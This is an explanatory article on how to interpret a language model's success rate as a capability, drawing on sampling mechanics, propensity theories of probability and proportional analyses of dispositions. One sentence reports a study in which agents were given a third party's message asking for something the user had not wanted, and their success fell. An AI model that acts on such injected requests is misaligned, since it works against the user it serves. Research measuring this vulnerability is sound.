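# Probabilistic and proportional accounts of what a language model can do

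## Sampled outputs, success rates and dispositions

Probabilistic and proportional accounts of ability explain what a thing can do by how often it does it. A probabilistic account uses the chance of success on a single try, while a proportional account uses the share of relevant situations in which the thing would succeed. Such accounts suit large language models because these models generate text partly at random, so a model may answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Yet developers and governments say without qualification that a model can pass the bar exam or can't write working malware. To draw such conclusions from repeated runs, someone has to decide how high the success rate must be for the model to count as able to do the task.

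### From a prompt to an output

Before a language model processes a prompt, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The core of the model is a mathematical function that takes this list of tokens and returns a score for every token in the vocabulary (Harding and Sharadin, *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, 2024).

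The scores are usually converted into probabilities with the softmax, which raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so that the results are all positive and add up to 1. If the vocabulary held only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax would give them about 67, 24 and 9 percent. A setting called temperature rescales the scores beforehand, which makes the highest-scoring token more or less likely. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the list, and runs the model again on the longer list. It repeats this until it draws a marker that ends the output or reaches a length limit.

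The same prompt yields different outputs because the software samples anew each time. The differences grow because each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. A model that happens to open a proof with "by induction" is then continuing a proof by induction, whether or not induction suits the problem.

Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token instead of drawing one at random. It is the limit of temperature zero, and in theory it gives the same text every time. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He used greedy decoding to ask a Qwen model 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, as far as Feynman's date of birth, and then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". He traced the variation to the server,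 which handles requests in batches. The size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the service, and it affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computer arithmetic rounds as it goes, so a different order can give a slightly different sum, which is enough to change which token ranks first when two nearly tie. With software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical.

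### The success probability of a prompt

Every possible output has some probability, namely the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it. Some of these outputs are correct. Add up the probabilities of all the correct ones and the sum is the success probability p, the chance that one sampled output succeeds. For a prompt x,

p = Σ π(y | x), summed over every correct output y,

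where π(y | x) is the probability that the model, under the chosen sampling setting, responds to x with y.

This p applies only to specific conditions. In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) define it separately for each combination of model, problem and language, with the sampling setting held fixed. Translating a problem from English into Swahili does not change the mathematics, but it may change p. When a model works as an agent, carrying out a task with software tools, its success also depends on its surroundings. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) added four everyday hazards around otherwise unchanged tasks, including a message from a third party asking for something the user had not wanted. The average success rate of 16 models fell from 69.5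 to 31.3 percent.

The sum in the formula covers far too many possible outputs to compute, so evaluators estimate p by running the prompt N times and dividing the number of successes by N. For a fixed task and set-up, p is a fixed and generally unknown number, and only the outcome varies between attempts (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*). The estimate is crude when N is small. Paganelli and colleagues drew five responses per prompt, so each estimate had to be a multiple of 20 percent. That is reasonable when a study pools thousands of problems, but too coarse to give a reliable estimate for one particular problem. If p is 3 percent, all five draws will fail about 86 percent of the time.

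A benchmark score is an average of many such probabilities and may not be close to any of them. In an example from Milletarì and Kundu, an agent has a 0.2 probability of success on one task, which comes up three quarters of the time, and a 0.8 probability on another, which comes up the rest of the time. Its overall success rate is 0.35, which matches neither probability.

### Dispositions and abilities

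Philosophers call a property that shows itself only in certain conditions a disposition. The standard example is fragility. A glass is fragile even while it stands undamaged in a cupboard for fifty years. Being dropped is the stimulus condition, the circumstance in which fragility is supposed to show itself, and breaking is the manifestation, the event in which it does.

Even for a glass, someone has to choose what counts as the stimulus condition and the manifestation, such as whether twisting counts as a stimulus or only striking does, and whether a crack counts as a manifestation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) leaves such questions open, and they also arise for language models. The natural candidate for the stimulus condition is the prompt together with the sampling setting, and for the manifestation, a correct output. Someone still has to decide which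 wordings count as the same request and which answers are good enough.

The simplest theory of dispositions, the simple conditional analysis, says that a thing has the disposition to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C came about. A glass is fragile, for example, exactly when it would break if dropped. Most philosophers gave the analysis up because a fragile glass in thick packing would survive the drop, which makes the conditional false even though the glass is still fragile. The conditional can also be true of something that lacks the disposition, such as a dead electrical wire attached to a device that makes it live the moment a conductor touches it. The analysis still has defenders, including Choi and Gundersen, who reply that the packed glass isn't disposed to break when dropped, only to break when dropped without its packing.

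Language models raise a more basic difficulty. "It would answer correctly if prompted" does not distinguish a model that succeeds 60 times in 100 from one that succeeds 3 times, and people disagree about how to describe such cases. The proportional analysis, on which a thing must show its manifestation in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases, can at least take the success rate into account.

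"Can" also describes abilities, which philosophers usually reserve for agents and their actions; a glass has dispositions but no abilities. Harding and Sharadin still borrow from the theory of ability because people use the same words for models, but they take no stand on whether a model is an agent. That theory's distinction between general and specific abilities matters throughout. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) illustrates it with a trained tennis player. She has the general ability to serve even when she is miles from any court and has no racquet. She also has the specific ability when she is standing at the service line with a racquet and ball, because she then has everything she needs to serve.

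A model can have an ability but lack the means to use it, like a tennis player without a racquet. When the research group Epoch AI tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on a set of very hard mathematics problems, the model ran out of its 100,000-token allowance on 3 percent of them. With ten times the allowance it never ran out, and its score went from 25 to 29 percent. Counting a run that hit the limit as evidence against the model's general ability would be a mistake, or at least would need an argument. But a model with the right tools and plenty of tokens can still get the answer wrong, just as a player with a racquet can still serve into the net. The question remains how often a model must succeed to count as having the ability.

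### Three runs in a hundred

Suppose we give a model the same hard mathematics problem 100 times, with the same wording and settings. The answer is a long integer, so a verifier program can mark each run right or wrong by comparing the output with the known answer. If three runs are right, can the model solve the problem?

When a model solves a problem only occasionally, people may say that it can solve the problem, that it can't, or that it has a certain success rate. One case drew all three answers, though nobody disputed the number of successes. In March 2026 Epoch AI ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ten extra times on the hardest tier of its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. In one of those runs the model solved a problem by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki that no model had solved before. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* includes it among the 20 of 48 problems in that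 tier "solved at least once". The headline of NDTV's news story *Deeply Impressed* said that AI had cracked a 20-year problem, though the story itself reported one success in 11 attempts. Naskręcki, in *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, gave the rate as 9.1 percent and concluded that the model "cannot reliably close the gap" between having the right framework and finishing the computation.

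There is a reasonable case for saying that a model can solve a problem it gets right in only three of 100 runs. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) counts a problem as within reach if any model has solved it on any run. By that count, 57 percent of the problems in the benchmark's lower tiers were within reach in October 2025, when the best single run had solved 29 percent. Part of the reasoning is that if a model can produce the right ideas at all, a later model is more likely to produce them dependably. Another part is that a model can have a low success rate on a problem even when it can do every step. If a problem has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 runs and needs about 710 runs for an even chance of one success. Epoch AI would count that problem as within reach after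 a single success, so a problem solved in three of 100 runs also qualifies.

Epoch AI acknowledges that this argument works only where guessing is very unlikely to succeed, as with answers that are large integers. On a multiple-choice test, a success rate of 3 percent would be no evidence of ability. For people who want to use a model on problems with hard-to-guess answers, Epoch AI recommends the single-run score. The "yes" therefore describes what the model is capable of and doesn't imply that users should rely on it.

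In one sense of "able", an agent is able to do whatever she does, so anyone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this simple ability and contrasts it with intentional ability, which requires some control over the result. Harding and Sharadin think the simple sense is too permissive for evaluating models. Their example is a program, UNIFORM, that ignores its prompt and picks every token at random, with all tokens equally likely. It has some chance of producing any text, including a correct proof of any theorem with a proof short enough to fit. If a chance above zero were enough for ability, UNIFORM could do practically everything. Harding and Sharadin conclude that an ability requires more or less reliable success.

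A success rate of 3 in 100 does not by itself make the answer "no". With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, UNIFORM would produce a particular five-token answer about once in 10²⁵ tries, so a model that produces it three times in 100 is not just guessing at random. The argument shows that the bar must be above chance, which on this problem is far below 3 percent. Answering "no" requires a further reason, usually the practical one that a tool that fails 97 times in 100 is no use to someone who gets one try. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies this reasoning to agents that operate a computer, for which one success among several attempts is not sufficient.

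A model that succeeds at a task 3% of the time is consistent rather than erratic, because it almost always fails. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats reliability as separate from capability. One of its measures, outcome consistency, is (2p − 1)² for a single task, where p is the probability of success. At p = 0.03, outcome consistency is 0.88 out of a possible 1.

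Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, recommend estimating the underlying success probability, p, and reporting the uncertainty along with it. If every value of p is assumed to be equally likely at the start, 3 successes in 100 attempts give an estimate of 3.9 percent, with a 95 percent chance that p lies between about 1 and 8 percent. Despite this uncertainty, the rate is the most informative of the answers, and it may be all that anyone needs for ranking models. But it doesn't tell a regulator, who may have to act on a yes or a no, whether the model can do the task. A more precise score also doesn't resolve an objection raised in *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, that evaluators treat scores as measurements of capability without specifying what "capability" means.

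Turning a success rate into a yes or no requires a threshold, the rate at or above which "the model can do X" counts as true. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) represents this threshold as a number α, greater than 0 and at most 1, and examines how much computing work a system needs before its chance of success reaches α. A model with three successes in 100 attempts probably passes if α is 0.01 but fails if α is 0.5. The mathematics works for any α, so the value has to be chosen on other grounds. Harding and Sharadin suggest that it depends on the capability. A single situation in which a model does something harmful, such as producing hate speech, may be cause for concern, but a single success would not be enough reason to hire someone as an accountant.

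The following ten cases include philosophical examples that don't involve computers and examples from language model testing. Each involves something with a success rate. For each, we consider which attempts the rate covers, how high it must be to justify saying "can", and who needs to know.

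## One prompt run a thousand times, and whether its success rate is a propensity

Suppose an evaluator gives a model the same mathematics prompt 1,000 times, at the same settings, and 300 of the outputs are correct. The evaluator would naturally estimate the success probability p at about 0.3. But p is distinct from the observed rate, since another 1,000 runs would probably give a slightly different count, between about 270 and 330. Nor can p be a property of a single output, which is either right or wrong. This leaves open what p is a property of.

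The question would be easier to answer if the software chose tokens truly at random, but it usually relies on a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long list of numbers between 0 and 1 that look random. To pick a token, the software lays the candidates end to end along a line of length 1, gives each a stretch as long as its probability, and takes the one on which the next number falls. If three candidates have probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 percent, the number 0.5 picks the first and 0.8 picks the second. The same seed always gives the same numbers, and it gives the same text if the hardware also does its sums in the same order. Servers often don't, even at temperature zero. But if an evaluator used seeds 1 to 1,000 on hardware that keeps the order fixed, and seed 17 gave a correct answer, it will give that answer every time.

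### From the die to the whole set-up

A propensity is a probability understood as a physical tendency of an arrangement of things, much as fragility is a tendency of a glass. In *Notes on the Doctrine of Chances*, written in 1910 and reprinted in 1978, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote that a die has a "would-be", which he likened to a person's habit, even if nobody ever throws it. He added in a footnote that even an endless series of acts is not a would-be, only a first step towards one. On this view, the 300 successes would be evidence of a tendency that the model had before the evaluator ran it.

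Karl Popper attributed a die's tendency to land on six to the conditions in which someone throws it. *Twenty-One Arguments Against Propensity Analyses of Probability* (Eagle 2004) describes his example. Someone repeatedly throws a loaded die that lands on six a quarter of the time, and mixes in one or two throws of a fair die. Anyone who equates probability with frequency in the sequence has to give the fair throws a probability of about 1/4 for a six, when the right answer is 1/6. Popper concluded that probability depends on the "generating conditions", meaning the die together with the way of throwing it and the surface it lands on. Likewise, a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, have a success probability only together with a prompt and a sampling setting.

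Popper never settled whether a propensity shows itself in frequencies over many trials or in the outcome of a single trial. According to *Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability*, his papers of the 1950s contain both answers. Donald Gillies developed the long-run answer. For Gillies, a set-up has a propensity of 0.3 to produce success if it is disposed to succeed at a rate of about 0.3 over many repetitions. Popper later preferred the single-case answer, that each run has its own tendency of strength 0.3 to succeed, whether or not anyone repeats it.

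On D. H. Mellor's single-case view, a set-up displays its whole propensity on every trial, because the propensity is whatever property of the set-up makes a certain spread of expectations correct, such as one sixth for each face of a fair die. Eagle objects that it is hard to see how a whole distribution could appear in one throw. This is easier to see with a language model, because the software computes a probability for every token at every step and an evaluator can print these probabilities. But one run displays only the distributions along the path it took, and the sum that defines p covers every correct output, most of which lie on other paths.

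### Running the probabilities backwards

In 1985 Paul Humphreys raised the problem, now named after him, that an earlier event can have a probability given a later one, but tendencies apparently can't run backwards in time. Humphreys's *Some Considerations on Conditional Chances* gives the example of a person who meets a carrier of influenza and later falls ill. It makes sense to speak of the exposed person's propensity to get influenza, but much less sense to speak of the sick person's propensity to have met the carrier.

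The thousand runs have the same structure. Suppose that 400 of them open with "by induction" and 240 of those end in a correct answer, while only 60 of the other 600 do. An opening by induction then gives a 60 percent chance of success. Bayes' theorem turns this around:

P(induction | correct) = P(correct | induction) × P(induction) / P(correct) = 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.3 = 0.8.

The figure of 0.8 is fine as a probability, since 240 of the 300 correct outputs opened with induction. But the software produced the opening before the answer, so a correct answer can't have a tendency to cause the opening. Humphreys gets a contradiction by adding the principle that, roughly, later events make no difference to the propensity of earlier ones. The propensity to open with induction is then 0.4 however the run ends, but Bayes' theorem makes it 0.8 if the answer is right and about 0.23 if it is wrong.

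The best reply, which Eagle cites from McCurdy, assigns every propensity to the set-up before the run. The set-up has a propensity of 0.24 to produce an induction opening followed by a correct answer, and a propensity of 0.3 to produce a correct answer of any kind. The 0.8 is only the ratio of the first to the second. Eagle thinks this leaves little more than a redescription of the probability calculus. That is a fair complaint if propensities are meant to explain what probability is, but evaluators need only p, a forward probability that the reply does not change.

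Another way to avoid the problem is to stop equating propensities with probabilities. Suárez calls this equation the "identity thesis" in *A Critique of Empiricist Propensity Theories*, and criticises Gillies's theory, which he considers the most accomplished of those committed to it. Without the thesis, one can treat a chance as the manifestation of a propensity, and need not find a propensity behind every probability calculated with Bayes' theorem.

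### Which repetitions count

A single event belongs to many classes, and its probability seems to depend on which class we choose. A man has one probability of dying this year as a smoker and another as a regular swimmer. Eagle argues that this reference-class problem remains even if we use Popper's generating conditions, where the physical situation is supposed to determine the class. On a long-run view, each description of the situation defines its own long run. A single-case theorist can take the entire state of the world as the set-up, but then no two trials are alike, and one trial gives no information about the next.

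The probability of success we assign to the output from seed 17 also depends on which set of runs we count it in. The success rate is 0.3 among runs of this prompt and 1 among runs of this prompt with seed 17. Among runs of every prompt that poses the same problem, the rate may be quite different from 0.3, depending on how much weight we give each wording.

Alan Hájek replies that every interpretation of probability faces the reference class problem, so we should take probability relative to stated conditions as the basic notion. Eagle thinks this is roughly correct, but points out that propensity theorists then lose one of their advantages over frequentists, since they had promised a probability that needed no such conditions. This loss matters little for language models, because an evaluator can write down the exact conditions (weights, prompt and temperature), which nobody could do for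 the smoker who swims. The evaluator still has to decide whether to include the seed.

### What a propensity would explain

Another difficulty for the long-run view is that a fair coin could land heads forever. That would be astonishing, but nothing about the coin rules it out, so the coin's physical nature doesn't determine what the frequency would be. Eagle points out that it would be circular to dismiss such sequences as too improbable to matter, because probability is what the theory is trying to define.

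The most promising response is to treat the link with frequencies as a rule for testing. Suárez describes direct testability by experiment as an aim of theories like Gillies's. If p were 0.5, the evaluator should have seen about 500 successes. The observed 300 is more than twelve standard deviations below that, so the evaluator can reject 0.5. This is how people test claims about chance, but it still uses the idea of an improbable result, so it provides a way to find out p without defining it.

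Single-case views have more trouble with rational expectation. David Lewis's Principal Principle is, roughly, that someone who knows an event has a 30 percent chance should be 30 percent confident that it will happen. Eagle asks why a single-case propensity should guide confidence in this way, given that it is compatible with any pattern of outcomes. Mellor can reply that his propensities are by definition what makes the corresponding degree of confidence correct. Eagle answers that this leaves too little connection between the confidence and the evidence. In the model's case we can at least trace the connection. A good random number generator spreads its numbers evenly between 0 and 1, so a token assigned 24 percent of that range gets picked about 24 percent of the time.

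Eagle's most damaging charge may be that "propensity" is an empty label. Saying that a drug puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue" only repeats that it puts people to sleep, and citing a propensity of 0.3 to succeed may explain a success rate of 0.3 no better. The label may be empty on its own, but a defender can point to the properties that underlie the propensity. A coin's propensity to land heads depends on its shape, its balance and how it is tossed, and a model's propensity to succeed depends on its weights and the sampling rule. Anyone with access to the weights and the sampling rule can compute the probability of any given output without counting successes.

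### Whether a seeded run has a chance of success

Once the seed is fixed, though, the run's outcome is determined. Mellor and another single-case theorist, Ronald Giere, held that in a deterministic world all chances are 0 or 1. On their view, the run with seed 17 had a chance of success of 1, a run that failed had a chance of 0, and the 0.3 reflects only the evaluator's ignorance of each seed's outcome.

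Eagle counts this as a reason to reject their theories. Coins, dice and roulette wheels are the standard examples of chance, and a theory that excludes them is probably not a theory of chance. The scientific example is classical statistical mechanics, which explains the behaviour of gases by assigning probabilities to the motions of molecules that follow deterministic laws. Its success would be hard to understand if those probabilities weren't real. Popper tried to avoid the problem by arguing that large-scale events are not deterministic, an argument Eagle finds ad hoc.

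The alternative is to accept deterministic chance, meaning objective chances between 0 and 1 in a system whose complete state determines the outcome. A defender can say that these chances apply to a description that omits some of that state. "What would happen if I tossed this coin?" omits the exact speed and angle, so it has no single answer even if physics is deterministic. "Would the model get it right if I asked again?" omits the seed in the same way. On this account, p = 0.3 is a real chance for the set-up described without its seed, compatible with a chance of 1 for the set-up described with seed 17.

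A frequentist can define p without chance, as the proportion of seeds that lead to a right answer. If seeds are 32-bit numbers, there are 4,294,967,296 of them, and each leads to a right or a wrong answer, so there is an exact proportion of successes. This version avoids a standard objection to hypothetical frequencies, that there is no fact about how a chancy coin would have landed in tosses that nobody made, because there is a fact about what seed 1,001 would have produced. But the proportion depends on how many seeds the programmer happened to allow. With two seeds it could only be 0, ½ or 1, although the model and its computed probabilities would be the same.

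That points to a third candidate, the computed distribution. The formula for p adds up probabilities from that distribution and doesn't include the seed. The softmax also makes the model's numbers obey the axioms of probability, whereas Eagle complains that propensity theorists struggle to explain why a physical tendency should obey them. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* observes that some quantities obey the axioms and still don't count as probabilities, because they don't play the right role in our thinking. If a faulty generator produced only numbers below 0.5, the computed distribution would still give 0.3, but every run might fail, and nobody who knew about the fault should expect three successes in ten.

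The success rate p is best understood as a property of the model, prompt and sampling setting together, with the seed left out. It can be called a chance if the generator works properly and whoever picks the seeds does so without regard to the results. People who reject deterministic chance can call it an expected share of seeds and will make nearly all the same predictions. In *Philosophy of Probability and Statistical Modelling*, Suárez argues that attempts to make probability purely objective or purely subjective all fail, and p has elements of both. The distribution doesn't depend on what anyone believes, but 0.3 is the right degree of confidence only for someone who doesn't know what the seed will produce. This matters if a company ships a product with a fixed seed, because every customer who enters this prompt will then get the same answer, whether right or wrong.

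### Mr. Brown and the reset context

Psychologists had a similar problem with human test-takers. In their 1968 textbook on test theory, Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick defined a person's true score as their average score over many repetitions of the test. But people remember their answers, learn and get tired, so actually repeating the test would not reliably give this average. Lord and Novick borrowed a thought experiment from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, in which someone repeatedly asks Mr. Brown whether he favours the United Nations, washing his brain after each answer. Mr. Brown isn't sure what he thinks, so his answer varies, and the share of favourable answers gives his probability of answering favourably. Lord and Novick called the distribution of these imagined answers a propensity distribution.

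Other test theorists also gave probabilities to individuals. *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis*, by the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, assigns each person a probability of success on each question. The probability is λ/(1 + λ), where λ is a number for the person multiplied by a number for the question. If the person's number is 3 and the question's is 0.5, then λ is 1.5 and the probability of a correct answer is 60 percent. *Some Latent Trait Models*, by Allan Birnbaum, leaves open whether the probability ranges over persons alone or over persons and repetitions.

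Holland (1990) named the two readings "stochastic subject", where the randomness is inside the person, as with Mr. Brown, and "random sampling", where it comes from drawing people out of a population. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, illustrate the difference with John, who has a probability of 0.7 of correctly answering "2 + 2 = …". If John is a stochastic subject, he would get it right about 70 percent of the time. On the sampling reading, 70 percent of people with John's level of intelligence always get it right and the other 30 percent never do. The results look the same either way when each person answers only once. Borsboom and colleagues conclude that nobody can test the assumption connecting the two readings, because the test would require the brainwashing.

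With a language model, an evaluator can carry out the brainwashing. Once the software clears the context, the model keeps no trace of the previous attempt, and its weights are unchanged. But opening a new conversation doesn't reset a product that stores memories of past ones, and an agent may find files it left behind on an earlier run. When the reset is complete, two runs per problem are enough to tell the readings apart. If a model has a success probability of 0.7 on every problem in a set, its two attempts will agree (both right or both wrong) on about 58 percent of the problems. If it always solves 70 percent of the problems and never solves the rest, its attempts will agree on all of them.

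Holland's contrast also applies to the seed. If we count the seed as part of the subject, each seeded run is like a person who always or never gets the sum right, and p is the share of the population who always do. If we leave it out, the model is a stochastic subject. The choice affects what "can" means. On the sampling reading, each individual either can add 2 and 2 or can't, and 0.7 is the share who can. For a stochastic subject with a probability of 0.7, the answer depends on how high a probability we require for "can". People who ask what a model can do rarely mean the model with one particular seed, so they have to set that threshold.

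Lord and Novick define a true score by repetitions of one test, so every test measures its own true score perfectly, even if it measures no particular ability. Likewise, the thousand runs measure the model's success probability on this prompt very well, but they don't by themselves show whether the model can do mathematics.

### The other sense of "propensity"

AI evaluators also use "propensity" to mean a behavioural tendency, such as flattering users or taking risks. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines propensities as a model's systematic tendencies to produce particular behaviours. It contrasts them with capabilities, because more capability always helps on a task, whereas a model can have too much or too little of a propensity. One of its examples is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30, and a 1 percent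 chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the second is best, but a very cautious model will take the first and a reckless one the third.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give each task an "ideal band" on a scale for the propensity. The probability of success is close to 1 in the middle of the band, about one half at its edges, and lower outside it. They get this shape by multiplying two S-shaped curves, one rising at the lower edge and one falling at the upper edge, and rescaling the result. They tried this on six families of language models, which they pushed in either direction on four propensities: risk aversion, extraversion, a preference for red over blue, and a readiness to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. Propensities estimated from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and propensities and capabilities together predicted it better than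 either alone.

A propensity in this sense is a position on a scale, not a probability. The formula combines it with the task's band to give a probability of success, which corresponds to p. For the gamble, the band for risk aversion runs from −3 to 1. With the formula's sharpness set to 1, a model at 2 on the scale would choose correctly about 17 percent of the time. The same model, still at 2, would succeed about 95 percent of the time on a task with a band from −3 to 4.

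## A concrete block with one weak spot, and the proportional analysis of dispositions

A success probability applies to one prompt, but a claim such as "the model can do algebra" covers many prompts. Similarly, calling a glass fragile summarises what would happen in many possible falls, from any height, at any angle, onto carpet or stone. The glass would break in some of these falls and survive others.

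The philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman tried to explain how the summary works. One example in Manley and Wasserman (2008), *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, is a sturdy concrete block that withstands almost anything but has an "Achilles' heel". If it lands on one particular corner, at the right angle and with the right force, a chain reaction breaks it apart. The reverse case is a crystal glass that breaks in every kind of fall except one. A theory of fragility should correctly classify the glass as fragile and the block as not fragile.

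### Why no single conditional sorts them

The simple conditional analysis, on which a thing is fragile exactly when it would break if dropped, doesn't say what sort of drop it means, so an obvious repair is to specify one. Vetter's *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, a reply to Manley and Wasserman, quotes their example of a drop on Earth, from exactly one metre, onto a surface of a stated hardness, through something as dense as air. This excludes the packing material that would save a fragile glass. But the specified drop may also be the one that breaks the concrete block, in which case the block counts as fragile, or the one that the glass survives, in which case the glass doesn't. Choosing a different drop doesn't help, because someone can always imagine a block with a weak spot that makes it break in that drop.

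Conditionals also don't come in degrees, although fragility does, since a champagne glass is more fragile than a tumbler. On the standard account, "it would break if dropped like that" is true when the thing breaks in all the closest possible worlds in which someone drops it like that, so a single exception makes the conditional false. A possible world is a complete way things might have gone, and the closest ones are those most like the actual world.

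Vetter (2013), in *Multi-track dispositions*, argues that widening the stimulus condition to cover every way of breaking something also fails. A glass may break when a spoon hits it or when a soprano sings at it, and an old wooden chair may split when someone moves it to a room with a different temperature. If fragility were the disposition to break when hit with a hammer, a glass that shatters at a soprano's high note would not be showing its fragility. But if we use a general word, "stressed", for all these conditions, a fragile vase might still not break if stressed. Its owner may be careful never to hit it, so the most likely way for it to be stressed is a move to a warmer room, which does it no harm.

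### A suitable proportion of cases

Manley and Wasserman keep the link with conditionals but use a large number of them. Their proposal is:

N is disposed to M when C if and only if it would M in some suitable proportion of C-cases.

Here N is the object, M is the manifestation and C is the stimulus condition. A C-case is one specific way for C to occur, with every detail that could affect the result specified. Each way of dropping the block is a C-case with its own conditional. The block satisfies very few of these conditionals and the glass satisfies nearly all of them, so any threshold between those two proportions will classify both correctly.

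The proposal also deals with the older counterexamples. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, a glass in thick packing is still fragile because it would break in a suitable proportion of all the cases in which something strikes it, and only some of those cases include the packing. A steel bar next to a device that would shatter it at the first knock isn't fragile, because too few cases include such a device.

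One thing is more fragile than another if it would break in more of the cases. Context sets how large a share of the cases is needed to call something fragile, so an engineer may call a part fragile when it is in an aircraft, though nobody would call it fragile in a kitchen. That share can be less than half. Manley and Wasserman imagine Fred, who is disposed to become violent in the evening although he would do so on only about a third of evenings.

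Some dispositions have no particular stimulus condition. A talkative person may talk when happy or sad, in company or alone, so a conditional analysis has no specific condition to put after "if". Manley and Wasserman let the cases be any situations, and count someone as talkative if they would talk in a suitable proportion of them.

Part of their reason for keeping conditionals in the theory is that beliefs about dispositions guide action. People carry a fragile vase carefully because they know many kinds of rough handling would break it. Beliefs about models guide action in a similar way. A company that thinks a model can do algebra will expect correct answers to many algebra questions it hasn't tried. A model that succeeds on only one oddly worded question is like the block with its one weak corner.

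### A glass with a 99 percent chance of breaking

Vetter accepts that dispositions are a matter of proportion, but thinks that Manley and Wasserman didn't take the idea far enough. A glass that has a 99 percent chance of breaking in every drop, whatever the height or the surface, is plainly fragile. But however it is dropped, it survives in some of the closest worlds, so "it would break if dropped like that" is false. Since this holds for every C-case, the proportion of cases in which the glass *would* break is zero, and their proposal wrongly implies that it isn't fragile.

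The crystal glass with one safe drop caused no such trouble because it survived in only one case, while the survivals of the 99 percent glass are spread across all the cases. Real objects may be like the 99 percent glass. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, a falling plate has a tiny chance of flying off sideways, and the philosopher John Hawthorne used this to ask whether ordinary conditionals about falling plates are ever true. Vetter holds that the plate is fragile whatever the answer.

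Language models are also like this glass if the description of a case leaves out the random seed. Unless the sampling setting discards unlikely tokens, a model always has some chance of getting a question wrong, even one it nearly always gets right. Taken literally, the proposal would imply that a model with a 99 percent chance of answering each algebra question correctly isn't disposed to answer any of them correctly.

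Manley and Wasserman considered replacing "would" with "would probably". They noted that this doesn't fully account for degrees of fragility, since a case where a thing is almost certain to break should count for more than one where it is only fairly likely to break. But they found it acceptable as a test of whether a thing is fragile at all. Vetter points out that the test requires two thresholds, one for how probable breaking must be within a case and one for how many cases must reach that probability. Context has to fix both, and there is no reason to expect them to be equal.

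She also objects to one version of this repair, which requires the object to have a high chance of breaking in each case. Whether it ever breaks then makes no difference, so the analysis seems to describe a disposition to have a high chance of breaking rather than a disposition to break. This is a strange way to describe a glass, but it is less strange for a model, because evaluators are trying to estimate the model's chance of success.

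Vetter prefers to define the cases more finely, so that each is an entire possible world, with its whole history, centred on the object at a certain time. In each such world the glass either breaks or doesn't, so no chance remains within a case. The 99 percent glass breaks in about 99 percent of these cases, and one threshold is enough. The drawback is that nobody carrying a vase thinks about conditionals that describe a whole world. Vetter replies that someone who knows the vase is fragile can still be reasonably confident that many ordinary conditionals about it are true, and that this is enough to act on.

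She objects to the version with two thresholds because it is more complicated, though she doesn't claim to have refuted it. She thinks anyone who prefers it should show that the extra structure explains something.

### How much is "suitable"?

Vetter also objects to the word "suitable". A typical fragile glass might break in 70 percent of the cases in which someone drops it, while Fred's disposition needs only 33 percent. The proportion is much lower if fragility is just the disposition to break, with no stimulus condition, as Manley and Wasserman suspect, because the cases then include all those in which the glass is standing safely in a cupboard. If the glass falls in one situation out of 100, breaks in 70 percent of its falls and never breaks otherwise, it breaks in 0.7 percent of all situations.

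So a suitable proportion can be anything from under 1 percent to 70 percent and probably higher. "Most" and "probably" are also vague, but they exclude small proportions, while "suitable" excludes almost nothing. Vetter asks what the proportion is supposed to be suitable for. The only answer she can think of is that it must be suitable for making the right disposition claims true, which doesn't help anyone trying to find out which claims those are.

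This is a serious problem for a theory of what "fragile" means. It is less serious for someone who can choose the proportion, such as an airline that rejects parts that crack in more than one test out of 1,000. But it means Manley and Wasserman's analysis can't settle the disagreement about whether GPT-5.4 could solve Naskręcki's problem. Both sides could accept the analysis, because it doesn't specify whether one success in 11 is enough.

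The cupboard example also shows that a threshold is meaningless without a specified set of cases, because the same glass breaks in 70 percent of one set and 0.7 percent of another.

### Dispositions as possibilities

In a later paper, *Dispositions without Conditionals*, Vetter proposes dropping the stimulus condition from all dispositions. Dictionaries define "fragile" with phrases like "easily destroyed" and "soluble" as "capable of being melted or dissolved", without using conditionals. Vetter concludes that dispositions are a kind of possibility, and that a fragile thing is one that can easily break.

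Breaking "easily" could mean breaking in some world close to a perfectly normal one. The concrete block is a counterexample, because landing on its weak corner could be the most normal event, and the block would then count as more fragile than a champagne glass on this reading. Vetter therefore uses proportions as well. A fragile thing breaks in a large enough share of all situations, though the share is always small, because even a champagne glass is intact nearly all the time. She describes the required share as "a few".

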